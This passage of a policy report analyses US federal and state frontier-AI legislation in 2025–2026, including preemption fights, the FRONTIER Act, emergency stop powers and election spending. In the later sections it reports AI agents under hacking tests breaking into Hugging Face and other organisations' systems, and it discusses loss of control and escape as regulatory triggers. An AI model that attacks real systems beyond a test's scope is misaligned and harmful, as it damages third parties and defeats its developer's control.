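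*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Its analysis ends in June 2026, before California's auditing laws. The finding is accurate for SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, but it omits SB 1047's influence on later legislation. That bill led Newsom to commission the expert report, supplied much of SB 53's structure and gave companies a reason to regard transparency as the milder option. An advocate who had opened with SB 53 in 2024 might have had to bargain down from there.

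Utah could provide a better test if Fiefia introduces a frontier bill as a senator in 2027. The state has no frontier law, and HB 286 failed before Mythos was announced. If a similar bill passes, the incidents will look more important than any earlier step by the Utah legislature, although Fiefia's new seat and the White House's changed attitude to AI risk could also explain its passage.

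## May 2025 to July 2026: federal rules offered in exchange for limits on state law

States could keep strengthening their AI laws only as long as Congress let them. From May 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and the White House tried several times to stop states from doing so. Their first attempts offered no federal AI rules in return. By July 2026, the proposed federal rules included safety plans, audits and a power to stop a dangerous model, and advocates had to decide whether these were worth a limit on state law.

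### How a federal law can reduce protection

A federal ceiling can leave the public with less protection than if Congress had passed nothing. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers to post a summary of their training data. Suppose Congress required the largest developers to publish safety plans but not training data summaries. A federal floor would leave those developers with both duties, but a ceiling that covered model development would stop California from enforcing its own, and no federal duty would replace it. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a guide to a draft bill of June 2026, lists AB 2013 among the laws that the draft would override. The guide objects that AB 2013 has no size threshold and so burdens startups and open-source developers. That objection is reasonable for small companies, but the draft would have freed the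 largest ones from the duty too.

Making a state's frontier law national also adds little. When a developer publishes a safety plan to comply with California's SB 53, people in Ohio can read it too. A national copy of SB 53 would mostly require the same five companies to do what they already do, whereas a national law on hiring software would protect workers in states that had no such law. Congress would have to add stronger duties, or powers that states lack, to improve much on the state laws.

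### From a bare moratorium to an offer

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation into their budget bill, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state laws. Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, which is for budget measures, so they rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Sen. Ted Cruz, then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the whole provision.

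The Senate struck the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes its defeat to opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans. But the margin overstates how many senators objected to limiting state law. Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, also voted to remove it after the deal failed.

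Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. In a November letter, the Office of Congresswoman Matsui (2025) opposed this attempt and a planned executive order that would threaten states with the loss of federal funding. Negotiators left the provision out of the defence bill they released on 7 December (Demand Progress, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

Four days later President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot override state laws by order, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except on subjects such as child safety.

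The White House published the resulting framework in March 2026. It asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and to avoid creating a new federal AI regulator. It proposed federal measures on subjects such as children's safety and creators' rights. It included no mandatory audits or safety tests for frontier developers, so advocates of frontier safety laws would have lost state requirements on those developers and received almost nothing in return.

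### Two bills outside the bargain

Congress had recently passed a binding law on an AI harm without stopping the states from acting. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Cruz and Sen. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the bill. The House passed it 409 to 2, and no senator objected.

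By then nearly every state had banned sharing real intimate images without consent, and most had also acted against AI-generated ones. The federal law added a national duty to remove such images and did not include a general ban on state laws. Congress can therefore act without first stopping states from legislating. But the act is weak evidence that Congress would regulate frontier developers on the same terms, because it dealt with a familiar harm to identifiable victims and its duties fell on people who post images and the platforms that host them.

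In September 2025 Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing two years earlier, introduced a much broader bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have required developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing them. The tests would have covered dangers such as loss of control and use by hostile groups. Developers that released a system without taking part would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would have used the results to propose permanent rules to Congress.

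The bill addressed the demand for evidence before regulation, because it would require developers to provide that evidence. It had not passed either chamber by July 2026. Like the Take It Down Act, it had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, so support from both parties cannot explain why only the Take It Down Act became law. That act was narrower, but it also had a more popular subject and weaker opponents.

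### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined federal safety rules with a limit on state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft ran to 269 pages and that two more members of each party joined in releasing it. Illinois's legislature had just passed its audit bill, and Trump had signed his order on voluntary model testing that week. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* suggests that the timing was probably not a coincidence.

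The draft included several modest measures that had failed to pass separately. It would have established NAIRR by law and authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the CAISI section drew on the Future of AI Innovation Act, a version of which a Senate committee had approved in 2024.

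Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish and follow a safety plan. They would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it put lives at imminent risk. They would also have had to hire a private verifier, licensed by CAISI, to check every six months whether they were following the plan and whether the plan was good enough. Illinois requires only the first of these checks. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could have sued to enforce the rules.

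In exchange, the draft would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), defines development broadly to include setting the goals of training, training the model, and deciding before release whether the model meets safety thresholds. States could still have regulated what happens once a model is in use, and enforced general laws on subjects such as fraud and discrimination. Trahan's office described SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws that the draft would "federalize", but Roll Call found no distinction in the text between federalising a law and preempting it.

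The limit on state law would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office argued that this deadline would force Congress to stay engaged. But the audit section would have expired on the same day, so if Congress did nothing, the federal audits would have ended just as the states regained their powers. The audits would also have operated for less than three years, because CAISI first had to write rules and license the verifiers.

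The same draft would also have extended a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats, and the trouble Congress had renewing that law is a reason to doubt that a deadline makes it act. Members had struggled to agree on a long-term renewal, partly because some objected to the government's cybersecurity agency, according to Roll Call.

### Who objected

Safety groups objected mainly to the limit on state law. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. ARI had started advertising against such a limit in Trahan's home state, Massachusetts, days before the draft came out. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said it did too little to justify overriding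 state law.

The Demand Progress letter to congressional leaders made the fullest case for rejecting the bill. More than 130 groups joined it, including the unions SEIU, AFSCME and the Communications Workers of America (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). They argued that nobody can separate a model's development from its use, because the main way to stop a model from helping with a bioweapon is to train it not to. A company could therefore claim that almost any rule about a model's behaviour regulates development.

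The draft's exception for laws on the use of AI weakens part of this argument, because a court could decide that a state may forbid a company from offering a dangerous chatbot even if the company has to retrain the model to comply. But the groups were more worried about the litigation needed to get such a ruling. A state attorney general facing years in court against a rich company might never bring the case. xAI's April lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act makes that fear plausible. Some of the letter's other examples are weaker. It lists state laws that require driverless cars to stop safely after a failure, but those laws set conditions for operating a vehicle, which the draft would probably have left to the states.

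Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights also objected that the draft left out civil rights protections, so people could lose jobs or housing because of faulty systems (Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026)). The draft preserved existing civil rights laws but did not require testing for discrimination. An advocate concerned only with catastrophic risk might accept that omission, but a group concerned with discrimination would lose the chance to win testing requirements from the states and get nothing in return.

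On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject the limit. The Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) names Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, as the organisers. Signatories to the letter, posted by ARI (2026), include Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of California and Doug Fiefia of Utah, all of whom had written AI bills. The legislators complained that the draft would override state laws without putting a federal framework in their place. The draft did have detailed rules on catastrophic risk, so the complaint was wrong on that subject. It was more accurate on matters such as how companies use copyrighted work in training, though general copyright law would still have applied.

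House Democrats were divided. Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam had put their names to the draft, while Rep. Doris Matsui had opposed a broader limit on the states in November. Among Republicans, Rep. Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which also describes opposition from industry. Companies had wanted uniform rules for years, but in exchange this draft would have subjected the largest developers to twice-yearly audits and heavy fines.

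### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. The bill dropped the provisions on jobs, education and research but gave the government more power over the largest developers.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
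|---|---|---|
| Limit on state law | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | New duties on developers in catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Length of the limit | Three years | No end date |
| Who must publish a safety plan | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years |
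| Audits | Compliance and adequacy, every six months | Compliance every year; adequacy at least every six months for very large developers |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency order to stop a model | No | Yes |
| Government office | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorised | A new under secretary of commerce, with no sum authorised |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

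The FRONTIER Act's coverage rule counts spending as well as revenue because a company can build a powerful model before it earns much. A developer with $100 million in revenue over three years could escape most of SB 53's duties, but the act would cover it if it had spent $1 billion on AI. The "very large" tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If cheaper training methods let smaller companies build dangerous models, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

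Large developers would have to hire an outsider each year to check whether they followed their own safety plans. Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, including those for models they used only internally. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response to the verifier's findings, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on that response.

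These assessments come close to what CAIP wanted, but they have two weaknesses. First, the bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could therefore approve a model with a considerable risk of catastrophe if the expected medical or economic benefits were large enough. Second, the bill requires a developer to respond in writing to the verifier's recommendations, but does not directly require the developer to carry them out. It leaves the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

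The bill's incident reporting rules would be a clearer improvement on SB 53. Companies would have to report the theft of a model or a "loss of control" even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI might have had to report its agents' July attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours. But the bill does not define loss of control, and a company could argue that it still controlled agents that broke out of a test if it could shut them down. Each day a report is late would count as a separate violation with a fine of up to $1 million, so a 30-day delay could cost a company up to $30 million.

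### The emergency order

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, starting with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and let it fix the problem, unless the danger was too close to wait. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide.

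To continue the restriction, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings while the provisional one was still in force. A final order would last 90 days, so a model could stay suspended for up to 135 days before the first renewal. Each renewal would need a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

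This procedure suits the kind of crisis for which CAIP wanted emergency powers, one that unfolds over days or weeks, if officials learn of the danger in time. The bill tries to ensure that they do by requiring verifiers to tell the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk.

The developer would have limited protection from a mistaken order. The secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing but could choose the hearing officer. No court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until a final one followed, so a company could lose 45 days of sales without judicial review.

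The bill would also bar any federal official, including the president, from using another law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might have complicated the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic that summer, depending on the reason it gave. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* argues that without a statutory process for handling advanced systems, both developers and governments face uncertainty. A frontier developer could therefore see some value in this part of the bill.

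### What Section 9(b) would take from the states

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The text leaves the meaning of "new" unclear. It could refer to duties that states create after the federal act, which would leave SB 53 in force. But the sponsors intended to displace existing laws too. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

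The clause is much narrower than the limit in the June draft. AB 2013 would probably survive, because summaries of training data have little to do with catastrophic risk. A state might even be able to revive SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, because that ban doesn't require disclosure, audits or incident reports. Developers would dispute this reading, and could point out that another clause protects state rules on the use of AI only if they place no duties on model development.

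In other ways, the July clause would restrict the states more. It has no end date, and it would apply from the day the act became law. Large developers would have a year before they had to publish a federal safety plan or hire a compliance auditor. If the act did displace SB 53, California could not enforce its safety-plan duty during that year, and no federal duty would yet apply. The adequacy assessments could start even later, because their one-year clock starts only when the government licenses a verifier that can take on a client. The bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules, but none for issuing the first licence.

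The limit on state incident-reporting rules also appears to protect more companies than the federal reporting duty would cover. The limit refers to incidents involving any AI model, while the duty applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, the limit would stop a state from requiring the maker of a small but dangerous biology model to report a theft, even though no federal rule would require the report either. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for not covering small, specialised models of this kind.

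### The case for accepting

The state laws an advocate would give up in this bargain are weaker than they may appear. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act let companies choose their own safeguards, and Illinois's audits do not start until 2028. None of the three laws allows an official to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would add assessments of whether safeguards are adequate and an emergency power to suspend a model. A federal agency could also use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers, which a state attorney general would rarely have.

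The state laws may not last either. The Justice Department was already challenging one in court, New York and Colorado had weakened their own acts before the acts took effect, and a later Congress could impose a moratorium with no safety rules attached. An advocate who expects to lose the state laws should be willing to exchange them for something.

The strongest practical reason to negotiate over preemption is the need for votes. A federal bill needs 60 senators and usually a president's signature, and many companies and Republicans want uniform rules more than anything else in an AI law. Safety groups that refuse to discuss preemption have little else to offer. The Take It Down Act passed without such an exchange, but it did not regulate the companies that build frontier models.

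This case depends on later Congresses funding the new office, blocking hostile amendments, and strengthening the duties as models change. Under the June draft, they would also have to renew the audits within three years. Bipartisan sponsorship might protect the law from a change of majority, which Berry and colleagues identified as the main danger to federal programmes. But Maltzman and Shipan found that Congress was more likely to amend laws written by diverse coalitions. A weakening amendment would do more harm under a ceiling, because the states could not make up for it.

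### The case for refusing

Opponents of this trade argue that a weak federal law would be hard to correct. Illinois can improve on a weak California AI law the next year, as it did with audits. But if Congress passes a weak law that permanently bars states from setting stricter rules, replacing it would again require 60 Senate votes and a president's signature, so the weak law could remain in force for many generations of AI models.

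A federal law's effect would also depend heavily on the administration in office. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary who writes the rules and licenses the verifiers. An administration that disliked the law could set low standards, license nobody or never issue an emergency order. State attorneys general could sue developers for breaking the federal rules but could not write stricter ones.

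Demand Progress adds that Congress could pass the useful parts of the June draft separately at any time. Legally it could, but Congress had failed for years to pass bills for CAISI and NAIRR, even though they involved no dispute over state law. A better argument for refusal is that the terms had improved. The May 2025 moratorium came with no safety rules, the June 2026 draft included audits, and the July bill added a power to stop models while narrowing the limit on state law. Each earlier refusal had kept state laws in place and given supporters of preemption a reason to offer more. However, Anthropic's Mythos announcement in April and the hacking incidents of July may have improved the terms more than the refusals did, and advocates cannot count on similar events before every negotiation.

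The case for rejecting the FRONTIER Act therefore also assumes that later Congresses will either leave the states alone or offer better terms. If a future majority instead passed a moratorium on state laws with no federal rules in return, the groups that rejected the Act would have neither the federal audits nor the state laws they had tried to protect.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the comparison between federal and state law depends on time. Suppose the federal law provides 2 units of protection every year. State laws provide 1 unit in the first year and, if Congress leaves them alone, improve by 1 unit each year.

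| | Federal law with a ceiling | State laws left alone | State laws blocked after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total after three years | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Total after five years | 10 | 15 | 1 |

Accepting the bargain loses nothing over three years, which makes an expiry date attractive. Over five years, leaving the states free to legislate works better, unless Congress or the courts stop them early. The limits on state law would also do less harm if Congress improved the federal law as quickly as the states improved theirs, but its record on AI gives little reason to expect that.

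Better drafting could reduce the risk to both sides. Congress could let states enforce their laws until the matching federal duty begins, and restore the states' powers if the government fails to license verifiers or appropriators withhold the office's funding. Companies would still get uniform rules, but only while the federal system was working. The FRONTIER Act as introduced had neither safeguard.

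## July to December 2026: incidents, an election and stronger bills

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems. In both cases, tests meant to measure hacking skill had led to real attacks.

Members of Congress cited the first breach almost at once. Two bills on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, appeared on 23 July. In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Rep. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called the breach "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the breach cannot have produced much of her bill, because the text on Trahan's website is time-stamped the morning of 22 July and the bill's main sponsors had published a much longer draft in June.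 They had a proposal ready when the news came, as advocates should under Kingdon's account of policy windows.

The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, but OpenAI could have argued that it did not apply to the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only if the company offers the system to others. The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

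### A voluntary accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. In *United States*, Tam classes both the accord and the administration's cybersecurity tests as voluntary, industry-led safeguards.

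The accord's signatories promised to use an external auditor, which California's SB 53 does not require. But no statute enforces the accord, so a company that dismissed its auditor would face no fine, and developers that did not sign have no obligations under it. Green-Lowe's objection to voluntary standards, that one holdout can still cause a catastrophe, also applies here. State law could make the promises partly enforceable, because a company that wrote them into its SB 53 framework would have to keep them or announce that it was dropping them.

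### What voters said about AI

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that the party also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. The state results may matter sooner than the federal ones, since a state under one party's control can pass a frontier AI law without winning over a Senate minority or a hostile president.

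Two polls differ widely on how much AI influenced the vote. In an NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called the issue crucial to their choice for Congress and another 33 per cent called it a major factor. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that only 1 per cent of respondents to a poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, named AI as what drove their vote. The results probably differ because the polls asked different questions. A voter can call several issues major when asked about each, and still name the cost of living when asked which one decided their vote.

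The NBC result is also hard to interpret because accounts of the question differ. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, say the figures are about data centres, while Crowell & Moring say they are about AI and data centres together. Neither version separates out concern about dangerous models.

Other answers do show broad distrust of AI. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC poll expected it to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Mills also reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns, told a Newsweek webinar that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about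 any one thing AI had done.

### Data centres and AI safety

Opposition to data centres was much more specific. Voters opposed development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) found that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line stances on data centres in their platforms.

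In August, researchers surveyed 1,000 American adults about data centres. Their article in Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, reports that 65 per cent opposed building them in their communities, as did 52 per cent of Republicans. Asked for reasons in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent the quality of local life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry, and they may not have been thinking of catastrophic risk.

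The remedies also differ. A town that refuses a data centre protects its water supply, but the developer can train the same model somewhere else. A law that made data centres pay for new power lines would not make a dangerous model safer. Slower construction could limit developers' computing power, which some safety advocates would welcome. But voters who want cheaper electricity have not asked for that, and they might lose interest once their bills fell.

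The energy issue has also moved faster in Congress. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would direct federal regulators to protect households from the costs of data centres. No AI safety bill has come near 60 votes in the Senate. Advocates can cite the election as evidence that regulating AI companies is popular, but the results are weak evidence of whether voters want mandatory audits.

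### The money and the candidates

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on elections based on candidates' views of AI. Public First supports stricter regulation, while Leading the Future wants light federal rules. Public First co-founder Brad Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), so the leader of a group once known for moderate requests was now helping to run a large election campaign. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit.

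| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei | The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $15 million in support | $8 million in opposition |

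Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who had little record on AI, so its higher success rate (85 per cent against 59 per cent) does not measure its influence. The candidates it backed did not always agree with it either. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

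The networks fought hardest over Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. He lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42 per cent of it on his race, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis of the committees' election filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). His defeat might have frightened other legislators away from AI bills, but it also mobilised safety donors and alarmed OpenAI's employees. After the employees protested, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

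By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, so the November results are a weak test of what their money could do. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI committees lost, including Darline Graham, a Senate candidate in South Carolina. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her according to UA.News (*AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*), or $4.1 million according to NDTV Profit. But Republicans lost control of both chambers of Congress that day, and several Republicans backed by Public First also lost.

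Two state legislators who wrote AI laws won seats in the House. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a San Francisco district with help from a committee that received $3 million from Public First. The city reliably elects Democrats, so his win is weak evidence of how AI affects elections elsewhere. Manny Rutinel, who co-wrote Colorado's 2024 AI Act, won a district that a Republican had taken narrowly in 2024. He made his record on AI central to his campaign, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Writing an AI law that companies fought did not keep him from winning a competitive seat, though the national swing towards his party may explain his win.

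### Five proposals

Sponsors of AI bills began to revise their plans within weeks of the election. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline for rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The same day, Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Anthropic had already shown members of Congress its own draft bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The table compares these three proposals with the Kill Switch Act and the ban that Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September.

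| Proposal | Main duties | Who would enforce it | Effect on state law | Text and sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, November outline | The July bill's safety plans and audits, wider incident reporting, and new disclosure and audits for AI that helps build AI | The Commerce Department in the July bill | Floor | No full text of the rewrite. Obernolte, the Republican co-author, has not agreed to it |
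| SAFE AI Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with an emergency power to stop a model | Federal government, through civil penalties | Floor | Outline only. Two Democrats and a Republican |
| Anthropic's draft | Risk tests, safety plans, incident reports and regular outside evaluation | The Commerce Department, which would need a judge's order to stop a model | Overrides some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Private draft, not introduced |
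| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut down a system, and report incidents within 15 days | The Department of Homeland Security | Its author, Rep. Ted Lieu, opposes a federal ceiling | Full text. A Democrat and a Republican |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Build no superintelligent system, and pause other advanced development until a regulator is ready | A new federal agency | No state could permit what it bans | Full text in both chambers. Led by an independent and a Democrat |

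The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July also has full text, and by mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Trahan's rewrite would extend it to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Developers would have to disclose this work and have it audited, which would address Helen Toner's worry about how developers use models internally.

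Changing the ceiling to a floor would remove the main objection that safety groups and state legislators had raised, but whether a state law met the floor could be hard to decide. Suppose the federal law required companies to report an incident within 72 hours and fined them $1 million for each day of delay, while a state required a report within 24 hours but capped the total fine at $1 million. The state law would have a stricter deadline but a more lenient fine. A court could compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole, and companies would dispute which method applied until the statute or a judge settled it.

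Some defenders of states' power to regulate AI would give up part of it. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill died after White House opposition, wants states to keep control of child safety, deepfakes and fraud but would let Congress handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

Anthropic's draft has the narrowest power to stop a model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and threaten in the near term either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could stop the model. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could act first and face a court only after a final order. Requiring a judge's approval first would better protect developers from mistaken or political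 orders, but the hearing could delay officials when they needed to act quickly.

On 30 November Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline that went further than his company's draft. It proposed letting the government block models that failed independent safety tests, and giving evaluators "employee-like access" inside companies. It also suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei said Anthropic already did many of these things and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company therefore has a commercial reason to want its rivals to meet the same requirements, though that doesn't make the proposals wrong.

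Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Casar replied that only a ban would be enough for AI too powerful for humans to control. His bill defines superintelligence partly by the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. AI had already entered Hugging Face's secured systems without permission, so the bill's pause and ban might affect work that companies are doing now.

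A few Democrats want legislation to cover more than frontier models. *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes Jayapal's framework, which would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, which Wiener had dropped from SB 1047 to win support. The framework is not yet a bill and doesn't define "AI company".

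### Sixty votes and a veto

None of these proposals has become law. Those introduced as bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before then, but in late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. He will have more influence in the next Congress, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post.

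With their new majority, House Democrats can pass a bill in January without Republican votes, so Trahan no longer needs Obernolte's support to get her bill through the chamber. But Senate Democrats still need four Republican votes to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House, 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have.

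A floor makes those votes harder to find because it doesn't give companies and Republicans the uniform national rules that many of them want. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". He has an interest in a weaker bill, but he is right about the 60 votes. Maloy's support for a floor shows that at least one Republican does not insist on a ceiling, but she sits in the House, where Democrats need Republican votes less than they do in the Senate.

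The president would probably veto some of these bills, but not necessarily all of them. In March the White House asked Congress not to create a new AI regulator. Yet its officials have since intervened in releases, and ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says the administration regularly prevents them "based on unspecified criteria". Developers who dislike that uncertainty might ask the president to accept a statute that sets clear limits on his officials.

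The Democrats also disagree about who should write the legislation. Some senators want a select committee or a joint committee of both chambers, because AI falls under so many existing committees. Incoming committee leaders, who want to protect their own authority, have lobbied against a new House panel. A bipartisan AI safety caucus of more than two dozen House members offers to help draft and advance bills, but it cannot hold a markup or send a bill to the floor.

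### Chip limits reach the defence bill

Congress came closer to acting on AI chips. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips, but lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, got it removed from the annual defence bill in 2025. Sen. Jim Banks, the act's author, said Nvidia spent $5 million fighting it. Supporters tried again with other bills, and a House committee advanced one of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). But the defence bill that the House passed contained nothing comparable.

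A scandal then weakened Nvidia's position. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer accused of helping restricted chips reach China. He returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board. On 1 December he conceded under oath that some chips had been diverted, as The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports.

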